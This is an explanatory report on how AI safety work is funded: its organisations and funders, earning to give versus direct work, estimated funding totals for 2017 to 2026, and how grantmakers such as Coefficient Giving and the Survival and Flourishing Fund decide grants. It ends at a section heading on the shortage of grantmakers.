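# Funding, pay and earning to give in AI safety

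## AI safety organisations, their funders and the idea of earning to give

AI safety is the work of reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons, or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. It includes laboratory research, testing AI models, policy work and training newcomers. The field is still small, but it grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

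Some people who work on AI safety are employed by AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Others work for governments. The rest work for AI safety organisations, which are separate from the companies and funded mainly by donations. AI companies hire from the same pool of people and pay far more. Someone who wants AI to go well and is qualified for either kind of job can therefore work at a safety organisation, or take the better-paid job and donate part of their pay.

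### Kinds of organisation

FAR.AI is a research group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to repair them. Its work has shown that even systems with superhuman abilities can have critical vulnerabilities. It planned to use the funding announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) to grow from 15 researchers at the start of 2026 to 30 or more within a year. The funding would also pay for workshops, a fellowship programme and a new technical governance team.

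METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures the abilities of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known finding is that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's *Why donate?* lists this finding first among the results of donations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally.

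Policy groups, such as the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), work on what governments should do. IAPS also runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs, and one round drew thousands of applications.

Training programmes such as MATS bring people into the field. MATS runs a twelve-week research fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, and pairs each fellow with a mentor from an AI company or an independent group. For the round that begins in January 2027, it offers fellows $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing. MATS says 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Many of them might have done so anyway, since the programme selects people who already want such work. Not all of them stay in the nonprofit world. An earlier MATS count, reported in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety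 and Security Need More Funders* (2025), included alumni at AI companies and in the US government, so a gift to a training programme helps pay to train the companies' future staff.

Safety teams inside AI companies do similar research under different conditions. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is Google DeepMind's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-run future). *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the team now puts much of its effort into getting safety methods into Google's products, and works closely with the people who train its Gemini models. No outside group could do this work. However, Google pays the team, and much of its work on Google's safeguards stays unpublished.

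Taxes fund government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. It also has over £15 million to fund outside research, and METR lists it as a supporter.

### Why the work depends on gifts

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who have not paid. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe fits this definition well, because everyone benefits, including people in countries that spent nothing on it, and they can't be charged for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual conclusion that companies and countries will together spend less on safety than would be best for them as a group. A company that spends money on safety bears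 the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and each company or country can hope to rely on the precautions of others.

The argument implies that the market will fund some safety work, but too little. A company benefits when its own model behaves reliably, so it will pay for some of the research, and some safety tools have buyers. Theorem, which Coefficient Giving has supported, began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup that develops ways to prove AI-written code correct. The market leaves out work that mostly benefits outsiders, such as public measurements of dangerous abilities or advice to legislatures.

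AI companies could easily afford to pay evaluators for their services, but they also want good reports, which creates a conflict of interest. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, it is funded by donations. IAPS refuses all money from for-profit organisations. FAR.AI charges AI developers for consulting, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps such income at 10% of yearly revenue. Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, though most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

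Few donors have the time to judge such groups themselves, so many rely on grantmakers, the people or organisations that decide which projects receive donated money. The largest in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research centre at Georgetown University and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund, so some company money does reach independent researchers.

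### Effective altruism

Many of these donors and grantmakers, and much of the staff, came to the subject through effective altruism. This is a philosophy and social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to do it. Its early causes included malaria, the suffering of farmed animals and threats to humanity's long-run future, the last of which led to AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people well before such machines looked near, and finds that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field since.

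Unlike most academic subjects, the movement had funders at its start who already accepted the argument. A student could meet the case for AI risk at a university group, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, and then apply for a grant from a funder who reasoned in the same way. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*. The organisation has since turned its focus to AI and remains one of the main ways into the movement. It reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a particular course, fellowship or similar project among the most important reasons for their choice of path. The survey could reach only those who had joined, and not every such project belongs to effective altruism, but the figure makes it hard to believe that the field grew by itself as AI improved.

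Critics see drawbacks in this shared background. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Their ethnography, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found close networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger that everyone would come to think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a related complaint that ties to effective altruism exclude outside voices. Some people in the movement draw nearly the opposite lesson. Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, writes in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that she wants her team to keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and habits of thought as part of its work on AI.

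Because of this background, grant applicants and the people who assess them often share assumptions and quite possibly have friends in common. This overlap has decreased somewhat. METR's donors, for example, now include the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, both founded decades before effective altruism began.

### Earning to give and direct work

Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate a substantial part of it. Direct work means a job whose own output serves the cause, which in this field is reducing risk from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the usual donation at 20% to 50% of salary and adds that the job itself should be morally neutral or better. The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, shows the reason for that condition. 80,000 Hours held him up as an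 example until FTX collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. People in the field disagree about whether a job at an AI company meets the condition, because some think the work there adds to the danger.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston who worked at Google, is a more ordinary case. He and his wife, Julia Wise, pledged 30% of their income to charity and often aimed for half. Over thirteen years they gave about $2 million, roughly half of it to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. 80,000 Hours compares an engineer like Kaufman, who earns $250,000 and donates $125,000, with the head of a nonprofit who earns $65,000 and donates nothing. The engineer's donations would cover the salaries of nearly two such nonprofit heads, and the engineer would still have almost twice as much to live on as either of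 them.

80,000 Hours itself points out that this does not show Kaufman did more good at Google than he would have at a nonprofit. There may have been no capable nonprofit leader in his areas of interest who lacked only a salary. In 2022 he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. The couple still donate, but much less, and they now expect to do most of their good through their work.

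80,000 Hours suggests that people choosing between working for a charity and donating to it ask the charity whether it would prefer to have them or, for example, $30,000 a year. The answer is less useful for people early in their careers, since neither side knows how good at the job they will become.

### The terms of the choice

An organisation's answer depends on what it could do with a little more money or one more good applicant. The marginal dollar is the next dollar the field receives, and its value depends on what would otherwise go unfunded, which may be much better or worse than the average project. Coefficient Giving believes it can usually point outside donors to gifts two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures passes over some strong projects. Coefficient Giving advises donors and is looking for new ones,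 and it has published no calculation to support this estimate.

A worker's replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the job equally well if that person had not taken it. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but 80,000 Hours reports that few of them have what the employer needs and that the best candidate is often well ahead of the second best. If so, a large number of applicants is poor evidence that the best one is replaceable. Donations can also be replaceable, when another funder would have paid.

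A field is funding-constrained when good projects lack money, and talent-constrained when they lack suitable people to run and staff them. MATS considers AI safety one of the most talent-constrained of the world's urgent problems. The two shortages are hard to separate. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that the main limit on its work is finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits recruitment because pay at AI companies has risen so steeply.

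Much of that pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which a company usually gives its staff in instalments over several years. Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonus and the yearly value of the equity. While a company is private, its staff can sell their shares only when it arranges or permits a sale, so an employee may own valuable shares but have little money to give away.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. A donor permanently gives money or shares to the account, gets tax relief immediately, and can recommend grants from it years later. US law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

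American donors must also choose between two kinds of nonprofit, named after sections of the tax code. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, but the organisation may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. FAR.AI is a 501(c)(3), and IAPS operates under the legal status of another, the think tank Rethink Priorities. Both kinds of nonprofit must file a public tax return, Form 990, which lists the pay of their officers and best-paid staff.

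### From donors to staff and back

Funding usually comes from a foundation or a wealthy individual; METR's supporters, for instance, include people from the trading firm Jane Street. The money often passes through a grantmaker, which picks the projects or advises the donor on them. Organisations spend much of it on salaries, which affect who joins, who stays and who leaves for an AI company. Those who leave receive equity, and if the company does well, some of them become donors too, perhaps through a donor-advised fund and with advice from the same grantmakers. Safety organisations' future income therefore comes partly from the companies that outbid them for staff.

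METR now refuses any donation that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that senior decision-makers were not involved and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

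## How much money AI safety work receives, and from whom

The 13 main funders of AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025 and will probably give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1 by Manifund, an online platform through which donors fund projects. The totals exclude most government spending and everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some of the estimates are little better than guesses, but the largest, for Coefficient Giving, is well supported.

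### Growth since 2017

AI safety received very little money at first. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects the early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money connected with effective altruism. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020, a wide range that reflects how hard spending was to measure at the time.

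Using the main funders' grant databases, McAleese found that three funds gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, about $4.3 million. McAleese left Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund out of Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice.

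McAleese also estimated funding from other sources: $32 million for safety teams at AI companies, $11 million for academic research, $20 million from two grant programmes that the industry had just announced, and about $2 million from individual donors. These bring the total for 2023 to roughly $145 million.

A few very large gifts are hard to fit into yearly figures. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all 13 funders combined gave in 2025. An institute can spend such a gift over many years, and McAleese left it out of the yearly figures. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to Bankman-Fried's exchange, made AI safety grants worth about $32 million between February and August 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, bankruptcy proceedings forced many recipients of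 later grants to return the money.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table gives Manifund's estimates, in millions of dollars. Manifund describes many of them as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly money from Good Ventures |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
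| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mainly advises wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit, also funds other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | New in 2026; Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors; makes fast grants |
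| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Accepts outside donations |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors who use its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Total** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total and accounts for 54% of the money expected in 2026, so the field still depends heavily on one funder. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that growing public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Astralis, a newer funder that the bulletin has since added, raised and distributed just over $30 million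 in its first 18 months, so its missing figure for 2025 does not mean that it gave nothing.

### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving has published several totals for 2025, which differ because they cover different work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for the wider category of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Fieldbuilding means work such as training programmes and events that bring people into the field.

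Manifund instead reached $409 million by adding up two funds in Coefficient Giving's public grants database, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324 million) and a fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Some of the $85 million probably went to work unrelated to AI. The database is also incomplete. It lists 189 grants from the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025, but according to the CEO's letter, the technical safety team alone made more than 200. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than $409 million.

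These definitions also affect how fast the field appears to have grown. Comparing McAleese's estimate of $46 million for Open Philanthropy in 2023 with $409 million in 2025 suggests a ninefold rise, but part of that rise may come from counting more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants were still only $46 million in 2024, when its total under a wider definition was $168 million. Under that wider definition, its funding roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

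In March 2026 the CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow later. In May Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. By September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, including $352 million in August. That total excludes biosecurity, which had received another $150 million so far that year.

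Outsiders can see only part of this. At the start of November the two funds in the public database showed $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Manifund identified three announced grants that were missing:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory
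- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into safety work

Adding them brings the visible total to about $527 million, roughly half of the billion dollars Coefficient Giving expected to commit. Some of the rest may appear in the database later, but for now the evidence for the full amount is mainly Coefficient Giving's own statement. It has little obvious reason to exaggerate, and the three grants make up more than half of everything it lists for 2025.

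The $1 billion is the amount committed, and much of it will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so the total overstates the field's spending in 2026. The Redwood grant, for example, covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three. Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to have the money early because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects more donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use the new money.

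Coefficient Giving now invests in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, as well as making grants. By default, it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. According to the malaria charity, these investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A list of grants would leave out any of this money that goes to safety startups.

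The AI commitment is easy to confuse with another that Coefficient Giving made in the same year. Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended global health programmes to $1 billion (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

### How reliable the other estimates are

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is among the least certain figures in the table. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The summer *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* based the $250 million on that sum and on the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.6 billion.

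Even if the foundation gives the full amount, people will disagree about how much of it is for safety. Its AI resilience programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of models, and the effects of AI on young people. A funder worried about human extinction might not count the last as safety work. Other AI-related gifts clearly fall outside the field. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, including local news organisations and arts groups, to explore how AI could help their communities.

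The estimate of how much money Longview would move in 2026 fell from $350 million in the summer to $200 million by November. The summer bulletin got its figure by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. This assumes that the website was up to date in December and that Longview would move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. Manifund's lower figure was a target that had appeared in Longview's hiring materials.

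Longview's total for 2025 is also uncertain. Manifund's table lists $60 million, but the profile below it says Longview directed over $75 million. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for one of Longview's funds, gives over $50 million for all of Longview's work, including on nuclear weapons. "Directed" can include money that Longview recommended but never held. Totals also depend on whether they count money raised or money paid out. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, its private fund for AI raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million, so the first total would be almost twice the second.

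Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, and the table uses this maximum as the expected amount. The table lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but another Manifund database has an estimate of $25 million, most of it a lump sum not broken down into individual grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes all its funding recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 organisations recommended in 2025 to one or two causes, based on their websites. AI received 86% of about $34 million, or a little under $30 million. For its 2026 main round, the fund planned to distribute between $14 million and $28 million but recommended $63 million, of which Tallinn provides $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million.

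Some of Moskovitz's money may be counted twice. Through Good Ventures he is also a main source of Coefficient Giving's money, and he supports Lightcone Commons. If any of these gifts are part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, they appear in the table twice. Other grants could be double counted too, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a call for proposals offering around $10 million in collaboration with Macroscopic, and both funders might count that money.

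These overlaps are probably small compared with the total. Suppose other funders had already counted every dollar listed for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, along with Moskovitz's $29 million and the whole $10 million call. Removing all that money would lower the 2026 total by $107 million, or about 6%. The uncertainty over the OpenAI Foundation and Longview affects the total more.

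### Government money

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government funder of this work with a clear published budget. Its budget is £66 million a year, or about $85 million at $1.30 to the pound, which would place it between Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the table. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding the whole fund to the table would count some philanthropic money twice and treat some company money as public. The backers have not published how much each contributes.

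Canada participates through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs part of the country's AI safety programme. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive computing resources and $165,000 (presumably in Canadian dollars) for one year, with a possible second year. One project uses statistics to estimate failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. Even the full $1 million is very small compared with the grants private funders now make.

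The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy, a private donor listed in the table. The European Union's AI Office buys some evaluation work, including the small METR contract. These examples don't show how much the US or the EU now spends in total, which would depend on how much general research on reliable software is counted.

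McAleese faced the same difficulty with universities. His estimates of academic spending from outside the usual safety funders ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whose research he included. He settled on about $1 million a year, plus the NSF programme. Another estimate he cites puts academia's contribution roughly level with that of the whole effective altruism movement, because it partly counts a large body of research on subjects such as transparency and robustness. The two approaches differ mainly in whether they count research as safety work if it was done without advanced AI in mind.

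### What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is probably the largest gap in the totals. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for 2023 remains one of the few public figures. He guessed the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, and multiplied each by a typical salary. He then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. The tax returns of two nonprofits supported the doubling, with total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. His model gave a range of $19 million to $54 million, and he thought the estimate was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

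The figure is badly out of date, but the method still gives a sense of scale. McAleese put the full cost of an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, a hundred safety staff would cost $60 million a year, and three companies with a hundred each would together spend $180 million, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Pay has risen steeply since 2023, so the cost per person is likely higher.

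A count of staff doesn't show which of their work reduces risk. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. The method came out of safety research, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped sell them. Counting its whole cost as safety spending would give a much larger total than counting only work with no commercial value.

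Companies also give outside researchers some support, though the known amounts are modest. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced its $10 million AI Safety Fund, and OpenAI announced $10 million in research grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's own service. Such credits can help researchers who need computing power, but they cost the company less than the same amount in cash and can't be spent on salaries.

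### Budgets of individual organisations

One organisation's headline figure can mislead in the same way as a total for the field. FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million in 2025 from several funders. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of Coefficient Giving's grant record, shows a grant of $28.7 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* shows another $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach. The two grants come to about $13 million a year and suggest that one funder, Coefficient Giving, provided most of the money. FAR.AI's funding has still grown a great deal since July 2023, when the same funder gave it a general grant of $460,000.

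Coefficient Giving's new grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or almost $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving says the total is more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years, which must have averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. It plans to expand its data work and its testing of AI models, and to add programmes on the economics of AI.

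Redwood Research will receive more than $35 million a year from its two-year grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the laboratory runs on a $36 million grant, which is close to one year of that funding. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to request more money for computing and higher salaries, so budgets can grow much faster than staff numbers.

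Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation, is its largest ever for AI safety. The grant is larger than McAleese's figures for the entire field in 2023, including company teams and universities. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Much less of this growth has reached small projects. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times that total. The successor fund started with about $1 million and is trying to raise more. Its managers argue that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small.

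MATS was still a side project run by students when it received its first grant from Open Philanthropy, $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient Giving reports that the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff and runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 participants. Coefficient Giving chose a success as its example, and many other small grants will have led to nothing.

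Grants alone do not show how much an organisation spends or holds in reserve. A group that receives three years of funding at once can look rich in the first year and poor in the third, even if its spending stays the same. Form 990 tax returns give both spending and reserves, but they usually appear many months after the financial year ends. The returns for 2026, the year of the largest grants, will not be public until 2027.

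### Compared with spending on building AI

Even after this growth, safety funding is small compared with investment in AI itself. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 70 times the $145 million that AI safety work received from all sources that year. The $1.85 billion expected from the 13 funders in 2026 is less than a fifth of Microsoft's investment.

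## How grants are decided, and what slows or narrows them

A grant from Coefficient Giving usually begins with one employee, the grant investigator, who finds a promising person or group and makes the case for funding them. Each investigator can examine a limited number of projects, so the pace of giving depends partly on how many investigators there are. Other funders divide the judgement among more people, or pay only for results.

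### From proposal to payment

Investigators find projects at conferences and in new research. They also identify projects the field lacks and look for people to start them, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. After a first conversation, the investigator usually writes a short summary for senior colleagues, who decide whether to go further. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says this early check saves applicants from preparing detailed plans that have little chance of success.

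Early conversations with a grantmaker can greatly change a project. Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. The grant investigator, Jake Mendel, encouraged him to plan something bigger, and Coefficient Giving eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million, as Mendel recounts in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (2025). Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem, a startup that works on proving AI-written code correct, and say they would probably not have been as ambitious without the grant.

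A typical investigation takes one to three months, or four to six for complex grants, and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what could go wrong and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. Because applicants have reason to present their own record favourably, the investigator also talks to people who have worked with them and to neutral experts. 80,000 Hours gives the example, blended from several real cases, of an applicant whose last project failed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since taken anger management training. The investigator must decide whether to count this against the proposal and, if the grant goes ahead, how to monitor it. Investigators rely less on calculations than they would in global health. Calculations can help with a narrow question, such as a bill's chance of passing, but investigators mostly use rules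 of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants.

Investigators often know the people they assess. Coefficient Giving requires them to tell their manager and the other approvers about any conflict of interest at the start of an investigation or renewal. Depending on how serious the conflict is, the remedy can be disclosure alone, an independent reviewer, or a different investigator.

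The project then has to clear the funder's bar, the lowest value per dollar it will accept. Nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, so funders set the bar by comparing grants with each other. In late 2022, after FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell, Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for work on AI, pandemics and effective altruism. Staff ranked nearly all its grants in those areas from the previous 18 months by asking which of two grants they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first million dollars may do more good than the second. They then sorted the list into tiers and chose a cut-off at which spending could roughly double before the money would be on course to run out within about 20 years. Their best guess was that only 55% of the money they had already granted would have met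 the new bar. Because the bar depends on the funder's wealth as well as the quality of the projects, a group can fall below it even if its work is as good as before.

Coefficient Giving's senior staff usually take one or two weeks to approve a proposal. The organization simplified this step in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

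Coefficient Giving generally recommends the grant to a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and sends the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. On these figures, a simple grant to an American nonprofit would take roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation.

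Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. The investigator typically contacts them every six months, and renewal depends on a new investigation when the grant is about to end. People can lose their jobs if a grant isn't renewed. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the farm animal welfare programme often gives grantees in this position another year of funding at the same annual level, though it doesn't promise this.

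### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several evaluators, called recommenders, to judge the same applicants separately. Its method is called the S-process, short for simulation process, and works as follows:

1. The application first goes to "speculators", trusted individuals with their own budgets for fast grants. Most groups that win one receive the money within a month, and the grant guarantees them a place in the main round.
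2. Each recommender states how much good successive dollars would do for each applicant. This means setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their numbers.
4. Software simulates where the money would go if the funders gave each recommender a budget of a certain size.
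5. The funders study the simulations and decide how much money to entrust to each recommender's judgement.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar to group B at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. With $500,000 to spend, the first $200,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 6 points. The remaining $300,000 is split so that the next dollar to either group is worth the same. A ends up with $300,000 and B with $200,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4 points.

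In the S-process, an applicant can get money from one enthusiastic recommender even if the others are unimpressed. This helps unusual projects, but one person's mistake can also get a bad project funded. A round takes six to eight months, although the speculators' grants cover some of the wait. Lightcone Commons uses the same method but hopes to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants and evaluators.

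SFF also promises to match what some groups raise from others, for example by giving $2 for every $1, up to a limit. This encourages the groups to find more donors.

### Regranting, open calls and prizes

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and that person makes grants without asking a committee. Manifund's regranting programme makes its decisions public and can pay out within days. This suits small projects. Manifund's 234 grants of all kinds in 2025 averaged about $26,000, while those from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund averaged about $1.7 million.

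Open calls reach people grantmakers don't already know. For Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, applicants first filled in a form that took about an hour, and most heard back within a week. Those who passed spent two to six hours on a full proposal, and the best proposals went on to an ordinary grant investigation. Coefficient Giving weighed the plan for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's record and judgement, the project's dangers and its cost together, without a published scoring formula. For a first grant, it usually preferred to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. It closed the call in January 2026 to give staff more time to identify gaps and find people to fill them. The change may produce better projects, but it makes it harder for outsiders to be considered.

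Prizes pay only those who succeed, so the funder needs to judge results rather than promises. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million. AI safety has fewer goals that are as easy to check. A prize could reward a proof or a tool that meets a fixed standard, but a prize for advising a government well would be hard to design. A small nonprofit also can't pay salaries from a prize it hasn't won.

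Some schemes pay for results while still providing money at the start. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, "impact futures" can increase speculators' budgets as a reward for good early bets. In an impact market, investors fund a project and sell their shares to a charitable funder if it turns out well. A wiki entry, *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, quotes a plan by the blog Astral Codex Ten to offer shares in projects that its grants programme had turned down. Five funding programmes were possible buyers, and any profits had to go to charity.

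### The shortage of grantmakers

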